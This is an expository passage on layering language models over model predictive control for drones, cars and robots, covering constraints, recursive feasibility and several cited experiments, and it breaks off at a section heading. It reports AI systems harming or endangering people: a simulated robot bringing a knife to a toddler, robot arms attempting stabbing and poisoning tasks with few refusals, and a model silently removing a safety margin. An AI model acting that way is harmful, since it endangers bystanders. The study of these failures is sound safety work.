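# Safety assurance when language models supply high-level decisions to model predictive control

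## How model predictive control works and where a language model fits

Model predictive control (MPC) controls a machine by repeatedly planning a short time ahead. Many times a second, a computer works out the best sequence of movements for the next moment or two, carries out the first, measures where the machine is now, and plans again. Engineers use MPC to control drones, cars, walking robots, buildings and energy systems.

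In some experimental vehicles, researchers have placed a language model above this planner. It is either a large language model, which learns from vast collections of text to produce text, or a vision-language model, which also accepts images. The language model makes slow decisions, such as where to land or how much room to leave a pedestrian, and MPC turns them into motion. Engineers can prove useful properties of MPC under stated assumptions but very little about a language model, and it is unclear how much of the proof still holds when the two are combined.

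A delivery drone may have to land on a marked pad in a suburban yard. People may walk out of the house, a car may pull into the drive, and the pad may turn out to be unusable. Ghazanfari and Wei (2026) filmed similar scenes for *See&Say* in front and back yards in Fairfax, Virginia, because existing drone footage did not combine landing zones, clutter and movement.

### Planning one short stretch at a time

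The controller needs a numerical description of the drone. The state is the list of numbers that specifies the drone's condition at one instant. *LLM-Land*, a drone-landing system that Cai, Wu and Zhou (2025) tested mainly in simulation, uses nine: three for position, three for velocity, and the angles of roll, pitch and yaw. The input is what the controller can command, which in *LLM-Land* is the thrust and three rates of rotation. A model of motion predicts the next state from the current state and input. The cost function scores each plan, and lower scores are better. The constraints define what a plan may not do, and the horizon is the length of time ahead that each plan covers.

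Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of university lecture notes, assembles these parts into a standard optimisation problem. Slightly simplified, it is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\quad & \Phi(x_N)+\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_i,u_i)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_0=\hat x,\\
& x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i), \qquad i=0,\dots,N-1,\\
& x_i\in\mathcal X_i,\quad u_i\in\mathcal U,\\
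& x_N\in\mathcal X_f .
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\hat x$ is the current state estimated from the drone's sensors, and the plan must start there. The function $f$ is the model of motion, which determines each predicted state $x_{i+1}$ from the state and input before it. The horizon has $N$ steps of equal length, so twenty steps of 0.05 seconds give a horizon of one second. The sets $\mathcal X_i$ and $\mathcal U$ contain the permitted states and inputs, such as positions clear of walls, speeds below a maximum, and thrust that the motors can deliver. The stage cost $\ell$ applies at each step. In LLM-Land it penalized deviation from a reference path, control effort, and abrupt changes of command. The terminal cost $\Phi$ penalizes where the plan ends, as a proxy for everything that happens after the horizon, and the terminal set $\mathcal X_f$ restricts where it may end.

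A solver finds the inputs with the lowest total cost. The drone executes $u_0$ and discards the rest. The solver then plans again from a new estimate of the drone's state, so if a gust has pushed the drone sideways, the next plan starts from the displaced position. *From Shadow to Light* (Vahidi-Moghaddam, Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) compares model predictive control to driving on a clear day, when the driver can see the bend and the slow traffic beyond it. A simpler controller that reacts only to the latest measurement is closer to driving in thick fog, where the driver brakes when the car in front appears.

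A small example from Lee shows that frequent replanning does not make up for a plan that takes too little account of the future. The system's state $x$ is multiplied by a factor $a>1$ at every step unless an input $u$ corrects it, so the next state is $ax+u$. Suppose the controller plans one step ahead and penalizes the present state and the input, but not the next state. The optimal input is then always zero, and the state grows without bound however often the controller replans. Adding a penalty on the plan's final state, which here is the next state, fixes this only if the penalty is large enough. With quadratic penalties weighted $r$ on the input and $s$ on the final state, the system settles only when $s>r(a-1)$.

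### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a limit that every accepted plan must satisfy. If no plan can, the optimisation has no solution and the controller has no new command to send. A soft constraint is a limit that a plan may violate with a penalty. Designers usually implement it with a slack variable $s\ge 0$, which measures the violation. They relax the requirement $g(x,u)\le 0$ to $g(x,u)\le s$ and add a penalty such as $\rho_1 s+\tfrac12\rho_2 s^2$ to the objective function.

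Lee considers a cart approaching a wall at 1 metre per second. With braking of at most 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.25 metres to stop. If only 0.15 metres remain before it enters the required clearance, and the clearance is a hard constraint, the problem has no solution. If the constraint is soft and the penalty for violating it is large, the solver returns a plan that brakes at the limit and enters the clearance by about 0.10 metres. That may be much better in practice than having no plan, but the existence of a plan no longer shows that the cart keeps its distance. Lee therefore advises keeping physical limits hard, since no penalty can give the motors thrust they lack, and warns that softening a collision constraint changes what a "feasible" plan means.

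### Why a valid plan now can guarantee one later

A controller that finds a valid plan at one step might find none at the next. Recursive feasibility guarantees that if the controller can find a valid plan now, it can find one at every later step. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Benders, Ferranti and Köhler, 2025) treats this property as necessary for deploying a mobile robot safely.

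The standard proof works by shifting the old plan. Suppose that the drone has a valid plan $u_0^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*$ that ends at a state $x_N^*$ inside the terminal set. It executes the first step. If the model is exact, the drone is now precisely where the plan predicted, and the remaining $N-1$ steps are as valid as they were before, because nothing about the constraints has changed. The plan is merely one step too short. To fill the gap, the designer has chosen the terminal set together with a simple control law $\kappa_f$ which, from any state in the set, obeys every constraint and keeps the drone in the set. Appending one step of that law gives a full-length plan:

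$$
(u_0^*,u_1^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*)\;\longrightarrow\;(u_1^*,\dots,u_{N-1}^*,\kappa_f(x_N^*)).
$$

This may not be the best plan available, but it exists, so the new problem has a solution. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

For the delivery drone, a natural terminal set is hovering at rest in clear air, since the drone can keep hovering while its battery lasts. The guarantee limits the drone's speed. A drone that can slow down by 2 metres per second squared and plans one second ahead can never exceed 2 metres per second, because no plan that starts at a higher speed could end at rest. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial, explains more generally that a smaller terminal set also shrinks the set of starting states from which the controller can find a plan. Designers therefore look for a large terminal set.

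The proof assumes that the model is accurate and that the constraints don't change. Wind makes the model less accurate, and designers commonly compensate by tightening the constraints, so that a bounded error still leaves the real drone inside the original limits. The constraints can change when a person walks into the yard or when a language model redraws a no-go area in mid-flight. Lee cautions that even when the proof holds, feasibility covers only predicted states at sampled instants, so clearance between those instants, sensor errors and computing delays all need separate safeguards.

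### What the controller leaves out

MPC is well suited to much of the landing task. Given the position of a fence, the speed of a car and the maximum thrust, it finds an efficient descent that accounts for all three, within the accuracy of its model. It can account only for factors that someone has expressed as numbers.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a landing zone covered in burning debris. The pad is flat, within reach and free of obstacles, so the controller is able to land there, but the fire makes landing dangerous. The paper calls such events semantic failure modes, because the danger lies in what the scene means for the task, and every precise limit on the state may hold until touchdown. Less dramatic cases are probably more common. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware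 Safe UAV Navigation* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LLM-Land, points out that a purely geometric planner gives a person and a lamp post the same clearance.

Sinha and colleagues expect that some class of hazard will always remain unforeseen, even if engineers add a fire detector and then a detector for the next hazard, so they turn to a model with broad general knowledge.

### What a language model can pass down

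A high-level decision is any output the language model passes to the controller. In existing systems, these decisions take six main forms, and each enters a different part of the optimisation problem.

| High-level decision | What it changes in the problem | Example in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The target in the cost, or the terminal set | Land on the lawn, because the pad is occupied |
| Manoeuvre from a fixed list | Which of several prepared costs or plans applies | Pass the shed on the left |
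| Cost weights | The relative prices inside $\ell$ | Favour smooth flight over speed near a dog |
| Constraints | The permitted states $\mathcal X_i$ | Stay 3 metres from any pedestrian |
| Forecast | The model of motion $f$ | Expect a gust from the gap between two houses |
| Choice of fallback | The safe region that the plan must reach | Abandon the landing and hover in a holding zone |

A *goal* is the simplest of these. In See&Say, a vision-language model uses five consecutive frames to classify the pad as safe or unsafe. If the pad is classified as unsafe, a second vision-language model ranks alternative zones. An object detector that checks only for things overlapping the pad will pass a pad surrounded by people. Ghazanfari and Wei report a success rate of 97.5% on the pad decision, against 91.6% for a detector given a full list of the objects in the scene. The comparison uses 120 frames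 from three recorded scenes, so the difference is suggestive at best.

With a *fixed list of manoeuvres*, the language model can only pick from what the planner has prepared. *VLM-MPPI* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a relative of MPC that simulates many randomly varied plans and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower cost. The planner produces six candidate flights, including a shortest route, a high route and one that stays close to the left wall. The system draws them as coloured lines on the camera image, and a vision-language model chooses a colour. This interface is tightly restricted in most respects, but one of the six modes, named "aggressive", uses a smaller safety margin than the others, so the model's choice can also reduce clearance. Zhang and colleagues describe obstacle avoidance as a hard constraint, but it enters as a term in the cost function. By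 the definitions above, that makes it soft unless the planner also rejects colliding plans.

Changing the *cost weights* alters how the controller ranks possible plans, but not the form of the optimization problem. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) describes a car in which a language model turns plain instructions, such as an order to reverse, into new values for named weights and limits, each with a valid range and a default. *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026) uses a similar method for driving over rough ground. The language model proposes changes to weights and speed bounds, and the controller's feasibility constraints still apply to the resulting plan.

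*Constraints* act more directly on safety. In LLM-Land, the language model reads a short caption of the camera image and infers a buffer, for instance 3 metres for pedestrians and 5 metres for vehicles. The planner removes the unsafe region $\mathcal B$ from its corridor of free space $\mathcal P_c$ and plans inside the remaining set $\tilde{\mathcal P}_c\subseteq\mathcal P_c$, which does not touch $\mathcal B$. The language model can therefore shrink the free space but cannot add to it, so it cannot open a path through a wall. This is a useful safeguard, but removing too much space may leave no valid plan.

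A *forecast* changes the prediction itself. Wu, Ai and Li (2025), in *InstructMPC*, had a language model read a text, such as a description of the wind, and assign a probability $p(s\mid c)$ to each of several scenarios $s$ given the context $c$. Each scenario has a recorded sequence of disturbances $w^s$, and the controller plans with the weighted average

$$\hat w=\sum_s p(s\mid c)\,w^s .$$

They also proved a bound on how much extra cost the forecasts can cause as the system learns. The bound applies to linear systems with no obstacles or other limits on the state, so it cannot be used to show that a drone will avoid a fence.

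The last form, a *choice of fallback*, matters when something has already gone wrong. Sinha and colleagues give the drone several recovery sets, which are sets of states where it can safely remain, such as an alternative landing field. When the scene looks unusual, the language model chooses whether to carry on or go to one of these sets. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) extends the idea by using models that accept both text and images to find fallback sites, such as building roofs, during normal flight and store them until the drone needs one.

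### Models that steer directly

Some researchers replace the controller instead of advising it. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reviews end-to-end systems that map sensor readings straight to flight commands. Its early example is a small neural network that does not use language. It computes motor commands in 7 microseconds and can steady a drone thrown upside down at 5 metres per second. In *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), Rasheed, Ravik and San had language models issue the control actions directly. Prompts alone gave workable control, while versions with extra tools adapted better to changing objectives but could be more sensitive to constraints.

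The model in *OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) has a billion parameters and runs on the drone. Ten times a second, it produces twelve short-range waypoints, which a path tracker converts into velocity commands. It completed 53% of 300 real flights without any training on real flights. Its speed shows that a model with some command of language can sit much closer to the fast loop than the systems in the table do. But a path tracker follows the waypoints it receives, whereas MPC searches for a plan and rejects any that breaks a hard limit. Du and Chan (2026), in their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, find this tradeoff across the field: guarantees weaken as the language model is coupled more tightly to the fast loop.

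### Slow, variable and sometimes wrong

A general-purpose language model is too slow to correct a drone's tilt, because it writes its answer one fragment at a time and each fragment takes another pass through the network. In Cai and colleagues' 2026 system, each query took about 0.8 seconds on a small onboard computer, while perception ran ten times a second. The planner in VLM-MPPI replans twenty times a second, and the controller beneath it runs fifty times a second. *Autonomous UAV Navigation in an Unknown Environment via Multi-Trajectory Model Predictive Control* (2026), which involves no language model, gives 50 to 100 times a second as typical for the controller that holds a drone at its commanded position.

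Designers therefore run the language model and the fast control loop in parallel. The loop keeps using the last decision it received until a new one arrives. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), which reports 1,037 scored trials with 21 language models, concludes that a model has no clock and that the code beneath it should handle timing.

The language model's decision can also be wrong. The same prompt can produce different answers because most systems choose each fragment of text partly at random, and a fluent answer can be false. Du and Chan write the decision as $\theta=\theta^*+\delta$, where $\theta^*$ is the ideal decision and $\delta$ is the model's error. If large errors are rare enough and the fast loop tolerates small disturbances, the whole system should stay near its intended behaviour. They present this as a template, not a theorem. It fits numerical errors,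 such as a clearance of 2.8 metres instead of 3, better than errors such as mistaking a burning pad for a safe one, which have no comparable size and which the fast loop can't correct however stable it is.

Bad advice from a language model can also make MPC perform worse than it does alone. In LLM-Land, Cai and colleagues simulated landings near a moving person, with 50 trials for each method. Ordinary MPC succeeded in 34% of trials. Adding a small language model cut that to 6%, which they attribute to inconsistent and incoherent output. Success rose to 96% when the same kind of model could first look up relevant passages in a store of safety information. The controller's equations of motion were the same throughout.

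### What safety assurance has to cover

Safety assurance means showing, with argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often present it as a safety case, a structured argument in which each claim rests on a proof, a test or a stated assumption. Benders and colleagues define safety for a mobile robot as respecting its limits and avoiding collisions despite disturbances and noisy measurements. A drone that lands gently on a burning pad meets that definition, so assurance for the combined system must also show that the goals and limits given to the controller suit the scene, even though the language model may respond late, incorrectly or not at all.

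Researchers disagree about where that assurance should come from. Some hold that the language model can suggest anything as long as every plan must still satisfy the controller's hard constraints. Others think the controller should plan around the language model's delay by keeping a route open to each recovery set until an answer arrives. A third group trusts neither component alone and wants a separate safeguard, such as a safety filter, which changes a command as little as possible to keep the robot within stated limits, or runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor switches to a trusted controller when safety is threatened. They disagree about whether the controller's guarantees still hold when a language model changes the optimization problem it solves, whether the language model receives an accurate enough description of the scene, whether decisions can arrive in time, and what evidence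 should be required before such a drone flies over an occupied yard.

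## The case for relying on the controller's own limits

A language model that advises MPC does not command the motors directly. It can choose a poor landing spot or a hasty descent, but the solver still returns only plans that stay within the thrust and speed limits and keep the required clearance from every recorded obstacle. Engineers who rely on this arrangement accept that the language model will sometimes be wrong, but they expect the controller to prevent crashes, so that the model's errors cause only delays, discomfort or failed deliveries.

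The argument is tightest when the language model can change the cost function and nothing else. Let $\mathcal F(\hat x)$ be the set of all plans that satisfy every constraint from the current state $\hat x$, and let $J_\theta$ be the cost function after the language model has made decision $\theta$. The controller looks for

$$
u^*(\theta)\in\arg\min_{u\in\mathcal F(\hat x)} J_\theta(u).
$$

The decision $\theta$ affects which plan the controller chooses from the feasible set, but not the set itself. If every plan in the set keeps the drone off the fence, the chosen plan does too, even when the language model's output is nonsense. The proof of recursive feasibility, which shifts the old plan forward by one step, does not use the cost, so it still holds.

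This protection covers only the limits that define $\mathcal F$. Those limits must be hard constraints, the language model must be unable to edit them, and the controller must get obstacle positions from a source other than the language model. Existing designs vary a good deal in how many of these conditions they meet.

### An early design with safety in the cost

*LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023; later revised) met none of them. It placed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 above an MPC controller for simulated cars. A program describes the traffic scene in text. The language model chooses the car's reference path from three candidates, based on the three nearest lanes, and predicts other vehicles' paths in the same way. It also labels each vehicle as relevant or irrelevant. Next, it picks a range for acceleration and another for steering. The midpoints of these ranges form an "action bias" $\hat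 A$, a suggested action for the controller to stay close to. Finally, the model selects cost weights from a prepared pool.

The controller then minimizes $C=C_{\mathrm{trk}}+C_{\mathrm{act}}+C_{\mathrm{saf}}$ over its horizon, where

$$
\begin{aligned}
C_{\mathrm{trk}}&=X^\top W_xX+V^\top W_vV+\Theta^\top W_\theta\Theta,\\
C_{\mathrm{act}}&=(A-\hat A)^\top W_s(A-\hat A)+\nabla A^\top W_g\nabla A+\nabla^2\!A^\top W_l\nabla^2\!A,\\
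C_{\mathrm{saf}}&=w_{\mathrm{saf}}\sum_i\,(d_i-\hat d_i)^2 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The tracking cost penalizes departures from the reference path in position $X$, velocity $V$ and angles $\Theta$. The action cost pulls the acceleration and steering $A$ towards the language model's suggestion and discourages abrupt changes. The safety cost compares the distance $d_i$ to each other vehicle with a desired distance $\hat d_i$. (As printed, it also penalizes the car for being further away than desired, so the working code presumably applies it only at close range.)

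Collision avoidance depends entirely on that last term, so it is a soft constraint. The language model helps set the penalty for violating it, because $w_{\mathrm{saf}}$ is one of the weights it selects.

The relevance labels carry a greater risk. They form a binary mask, a list of ones and zeros that multiplies the data on each vehicle before the controller uses it. A vehicle with a zero drops out of the sum in $C_{\mathrm{saf}}$, and the controller plans as if that piece of road were empty. In one example, the car is going straight through a junction without traffic lights. The language model infers that a left-turning vehicle has stopped to give way, masks it, and attends to the slow car ahead. The inference is correct, but if the turning driver had pulled out, the controller would not have braked for that vehicle until the language model's next answer, and an answer took about 2.5 seconds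 on average. Sha and colleagues reduce this risk with a simple rule-based check for emergencies, which skips the masking step, but the check helps only when its rules detect the emergency.

The tests covered five driving scenarios with 25 scenes each and left out easy cases such as driving straight along a lane. A failure means the car did not reach its target area within 200 seconds.

| Scenario (25 scenes) | Collisions, plain MPC | Collisions, LanguageMPC | Failures, plain MPC | Failures, LanguageMPC |
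|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with signals | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Junction without signals | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Lane driving | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Roundabout | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Emergency obstacle avoidance | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The paper's text reports no collisions, but its results table records three in the emergency scenario. The difference between three and eight collisions in 25 scenes is weak evidence on its own, because chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six if the two systems were equally safe. The total across all 125 scenes, 3 collisions against 13, is harder to attribute to chance.

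Sha and colleagues tested the parts separately at the roundabout and at the junction without signals. The mask and path predictions alone left collisions unchanged, at two at the roundabout and one at the junction. With only the action bias and weights, collisions fell to zero in both places. The mask, which can delete a vehicle from the controller's view, therefore prevented no collisions in this test, though it did help the car drive more efficiently at the junction. Much of the safety gain may reflect caution, since average travel time through the junction rose from 31 to 42 seconds. The plain controller used one fixed set of weights throughout, and an engineer might have achieved some of the same safety by tuning it to drive more slowly.

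Sha and colleagues defend the design by arguing that the language model only influences the cost function and never issues a command, which leaves the controller robust to the model's slow decisions. That is a fair description of the action bias, since the penalty for getting too close to the car in front still counts against a foolish suggestion to accelerate. But a wrong mask removes the penalty that would have counteracted it.

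### Putting the limits out of reach

Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Hey Robot!*, came much closer to the ideal case. Their wheeled robot takes spoken-style instructions such as "be smoother" or "follow the closest human", and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites the cost function to suit. It may write new program code for the cost from scratch. It may not touch the collision constraints, which for each person $i$ and each step $k$ of the plan reduce to

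$$
1-\frac{\lVert p_k-o_{i,k}\rVert^2}{(r_r+r_h)^2}\le 0 .
$$

Here $p_k$ and $o_{i,k}$ are the positions of the robot and the person, and $r_r$ and $r_h$ are their radii as discs. The inequality holds exactly when the discs do not overlap. A second set of constraints keeps the robot clear of walls and furniture.

Because language models are unreliable at setting numerical weights, the system has the model rate the importance of each cost term from 0 to 10, then divides each rating by the average. It also instructs the model to write only smooth expressions. This matters for safety as well as speed, since a badly formed cost can make the solver fail even when the set of valid plans is unchanged.

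Told to maximize the distance to the closest human, the language model wrote a cost that minimized it in one of ten attempts. If the robot had used that cost, it would have driven toward the nearest person, but the constraint would still have stopped it before contact. On this view, an engineer can accept such a mistake, although a patient pursued down a hospital corridor might not consider that safe.

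Martinez-Baselga and colleagues then ran 60 simulations in a corridor with pedestrians, ten for each of six instructions, and had no collisions. Sixty runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 5%, at the 95% confidence level. With default behaviour, the robot averaged 2.5 metres per second, and its closest distance to a pedestrian averaged 0.22 metres. When told to drive carefully, it slowed to 1.4 metres per second but came closer, to an average of 0.15 metres. When the instruction described a factory without humans, the average closest distance was 0.33 metres. When the user asked for at least 1.5 metres, it was 1.16 metres, because the request was added to the cost, where other terms outweighed it.

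The constraint stopped the discs from overlapping, as it was designed to. All other careful behaviour was a preference that depended on how the language model interpreted a sentence. A hard limit of this kind would keep the delivery drone's propellers from touching a child in the yard, but it would let the drone pass at arm's length unless an engineer had written a larger distance into the constraint.

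The robot in these tests also had data on where everyone was. In simulation, it received the positions directly. In the laboratory, twelve motion-capture cameras, which a home or pavement would not have, supplied the robot's own position, and a separate filter estimated how the four pedestrians were moving.

### How much of the safety comes from the controller

If safety comes mainly from the controller's own limits, removing the controller should hurt safety far more than removing the language model. *VLM-MPC* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tests this for cars. Its vision-language model uses the front camera image to set the controller's horizon, desired speed, desired time gap to the vehicle ahead and two cost weights. MPC then computes the acceleration about ten times a second. The paper compares this arrangement with plain MPC, whose settings came from averages of past driving, and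 with a language model that planned the car's trajectory directly. The tests used 303 recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and covered speed control along the lane but not steering.

All the versions with MPC kept acceleration between −3.5 and 3 metres per second squared. The language model acting alone produced a deceleration of 23.2 metres per second squared, which is more than an ordinary car's tyres can deliver. Long and colleagues also measured post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, and treated anything under one second as dangerous. They sorted the scenes into eight groups by whether there was rain, darkness or an intersection, and reported the shortest post-encroachment time in each.

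| Controller | Smallest gap in any group (seconds) | Groups with a gap under 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.45 | 2 of 8 |
| Plain MPC | 1.10 | 0 of 8 |
| Vision-language model with MPC | 1.03 | 0 of 8 |

These results are roughly what this view predicts. Removing the controller allowed near misses, while removing the vision-language model made little difference to the worst case. Adding the vision-language model widened the smallest gap in six groups, narrowed it in two, and made the ride smoother in all eight, so it mostly improved comfort.

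The experiment supports only limited conclusions, for three reasons. The bounds on speed and acceleration contain slack variables, and the spacing behind the vehicle ahead is a term in the cost, so the controller's formulation did not enforce the good behaviour that Long and colleagues observed. Their controller also received the positions of other vehicles from the dataset, with no allowance for perception errors. Finally, the direct controller ran on GPT-3.5, so we cannot tell from the experiment how a model from 2026 would have driven.

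### A language model that adjusts the settings

A cost function gives the language model limited influence over how fast or how close to a wall the machine may go. Some designers want it to have more, because a user's request may call for a different limit. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* describes a one-tenth-scale race car that runs a language model on board. In the first of two stages, the model reads two seconds of data on the car's speed, position and distance from the walls, and checks whether the car is doing what the user asked. If it isn't, the model writes a correction in words, which the second stage translates into new parameters for the controller.

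In the prompt, the penalty on sideways error defaults to 20 and can range from 0 to 100, while top speed defaults to 5 metres per second and can range from −1 to 10. Several of the parameters are constraints, so the set of valid plans depends on the language model. The safety margin at the edge of the track defaults to 0.45 and can range from 0 to 1, so the model can remove the margin while staying within its permitted range. In one printed example, the user asked only for the car to reverse, but the model also set the margin to 0.1.

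The researchers tested the two stages separately. For the first, they paired each of 200 records of the car's state with eight commands, such as driving faster than 3 metres per second. This gave 1,600 yes-or-no questions whose answers a program could check. Retrieved hints and extra training raised the accuracy of a small model, Phi-3-mini, by 10.45 percentage points to 82.6%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 87.3%. The compressed version of Qwen that runs on the car scored 87.0% overall, but only 81.5% on the questions about driving close to a wall.

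In the second stage, they tested what they call control adaptability. They gave a simulated car four instructions (keep away from the walls, hold a set speed, reverse, and drive smoothly) and measured how far its behaviour departed from each. Qwen with hints and extra training reduced the error by an average of 52.2% compared with the controller's default settings. However, the default controller never received the instructions, so it was bound to do badly at reversing. The runs on the physical car were demonstrations and were not scored.

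Compressing Qwen made it generate text 10.5 times as fast on the onboard computer, at about 22 tokens per second. A full answer still took 5.5 seconds, down from 30.

The same experiments include both harmless and harmful mistakes by language models. In a demonstration with the car stuck against a wall, the language model wrongly described a sideways speed of about 0.09 metres per second as high, although its hints set the threshold at 0.5. It still chose to have the car reverse, and the car freed itself. In simulation, Phi-3-mini without hints or extra training failed to complete the run in which it had to stay away from the walls, and when asked to drive smoothly, it made the measured jerkiness almost eight times worse. MPC was running in both cases, but it carried out poor settings because the settings defined which plans counted as valid and which as good.

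### One manoeuvre at a time

Another way to contain the language model is to limit the actions it can choose. In 2026, an aerospace student at the University of Texas at Arlington did this for a master's thesis, using a simulated four-rotor drone with a camera that also measures depth. The drone keeps a three-dimensional record of the objects it has seen and updates it after each manoeuvre. At each decision step, the language model receives the record, the drone's state and the mission. It then picks one manoeuvre from a small verified library and fills in values such as the target.

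The restriction limits a wrong choice to one manoeuvre, and the next choice starts from what actually happened. The drone regularly stopped slightly short of its target because the soft obstacle penalty pushed it off the exact point. The language model then selected a small corrective move, which nobody had programmed. The student tried several models, from GPT-5.2 to a small one that ran locally, on tasks such as approaching a target and searching for an object. In the scenarios tested, choosing from the library made the behaviour easier to interpret and kept it better within the constraints.

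The language model lists possible obstacles, and an MPC planner uses soft penalties to steer the drone around them in the horizontal plane. To test whether the planner was needed, the student disabled it and let the drone fly straight to its set points. The language model still listed the obstacle correctly, but the drone hit it because nothing turned that information into a detour.

That result supports half of the case for the controller, because it shows that declaring an obstacle is not enough to avoid it. Supporting the other half would require a trial in which the planner runs but the obstacle is not declared. The thesis's abstract reports no such trial, and the design gives little reason to expect a good result from one. If the planner gets its obstacles only from the language model's list, an omitted obstacle adds nothing to the cost function, just like a masked car in LanguageMPC.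 For example, if the model overlooks a washing line across the yard, the planner will find a smooth, efficient route that may go straight through it.

A straightforward fix is to feed obstacles from the depth camera directly to the controller and allow the language model to add hazards but not remove them. LLM-Land works in much this way, since its language model can only shrink the free space. The drone would then stop for the washing line even if the language model had left it out, provided the camera could detect something so thin.

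### Whether a menu wastes the model's ability

By late 2026, the strongest objection to short menus was the performance of general models without them. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) described tests that the data company Toloka ran on a real two-armed robot. In the easier test, the robot had to put a single object into a container. In the harder one, it had to choose the named object from three and the right container from two. Each test had 20 fixed scenes.

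As a programmer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a conventional pipeline that detects objects, builds a three-dimensional scene and plans the arm's path. The pipeline succeeded in 60% of the easier scenes and 30% of the harder ones, and it failed almost every time on awkward shapes such as clamps, which its code was not written to handle. When Astra instead looked at the camera images and directed the arm's movements itself, it succeeded in 90% of the harder scenes. When it had to choose from predefined movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of even the easier scenes, and a classifier called Jev succeeded in none.

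Astra performed much worse with the menu, but some of that loss may come from the missing images, since Astra worked from text descriptions with the menu and saw the images without it. A fairer test would show the model the scene and still restrict its choices. Twenty scenes also leave wide margins of error, though hardly wide enough to explain the gap between 25% with the menu on the easier task and 90% without it on the harder one.

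A larger set of tests supports the same conclusion. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tested how well general models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, kept only the notes and code it wrote, and was then scored on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, but the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none loaded any laundry. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general language models now hold the top two places in its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every architecture built for robot control.

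These results are strong evidence that a general model can do more than choose among six prepared flights, but much weaker evidence against relying on the controller. A designer can let the language model request more than a fixed menu allows while keeping the constraints on how the machine moves. *Hey Robot!* already lets a model write almost any cost function, subject to constraints that it cannot alter. Even Toloka's most direct arrangement kept the robot's existing controller, which accepted target positions or velocities for the tip of the arm. Replacing that controller with MPC would let Astra propose movements freely while the solver rejected any that broke a hard limit.

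The combination suits a drone better than it suits a robot that handles dishes. A drone should touch nothing before it lands, so its designers can forbid all contact. The robot has to touch the dishes, so its designers would have to limit force and speed instead, and those limits would allow many more kinds of mistake.

### Success at a task is a different measurement

The published scores also measure task success, which is the wrong measure for a safety case. Artificial Analysis counted an attempt to shelve a box as successful if the box ended up on the right shelf with the robot's hands clear, regardless of how hard the robot gripped the box or how close its arm came to a bystander. A robot that nearly hits someone on every attempt could therefore outscore one that stands still and harms nobody. Toropov's 90% is likewise a success rate for sorting objects. A safety case for a drone flying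 over a yard must show that serious errors are rare, and neither twenty nor a hundred attempts can establish that.

Direct tests of harmful behaviour are less encouraging than the task scores. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then as the controllers of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the hypotheticals, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. The more important finding is that the models' sensible answers about a scene did not carry over to sensible actions in it.

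Model refusals offer little extra protection. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a benchmark in which the group Robocurve asked three AI systems to carry out five deliberately hazardous tasks with real robot arms. The systems explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of the refusals came from one model on one task. Some of the other attempts may have failed because the systems lacked skill, which is unreliable protection because their skill is improving quickly. The article concludes that machines need their own physical limits, as supporters of MPC have argued from the start.

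The knife example, however, is as much a problem for those who rely on the controller's limits as for those who would let the model steer unaided. Limits on speed, force and clearance do not capture the danger of bringing a knife to a child, just as they do not capture the danger of a burning landing pad. With tighter limits, the robot would still deliver the knife, only more gently. To prevent this, an engineer would have to write a rule about which objects the robot may bring to whom, and some part of the system would have to recognize both the knife and the child.

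## The case for planning around the language model's delay

A language model may correctly identify that a landing pad is on fire, but its answer can take several seconds, and the drone keeps moving while it waits. At 3 metres per second, a drone travels 4.5 metres during a 1.5-second delay. By then it may have passed the only other landing site, so the advice would come too late to follow even if it was correct and the drone had satisfied every hard constraint.

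Engineers who hold the second view want the controller to prevent this. They treat the delay as a physical property of the machine, like its braking distance, and have the controller fly only where the available fallbacks will still be within reach when the answer arrives. The fullest formal version of this approach is AESOP, which Sinha and colleagues built to deal with hazards such as the burning pad. It pairs a fast check with a slow one.

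### A fast alarm

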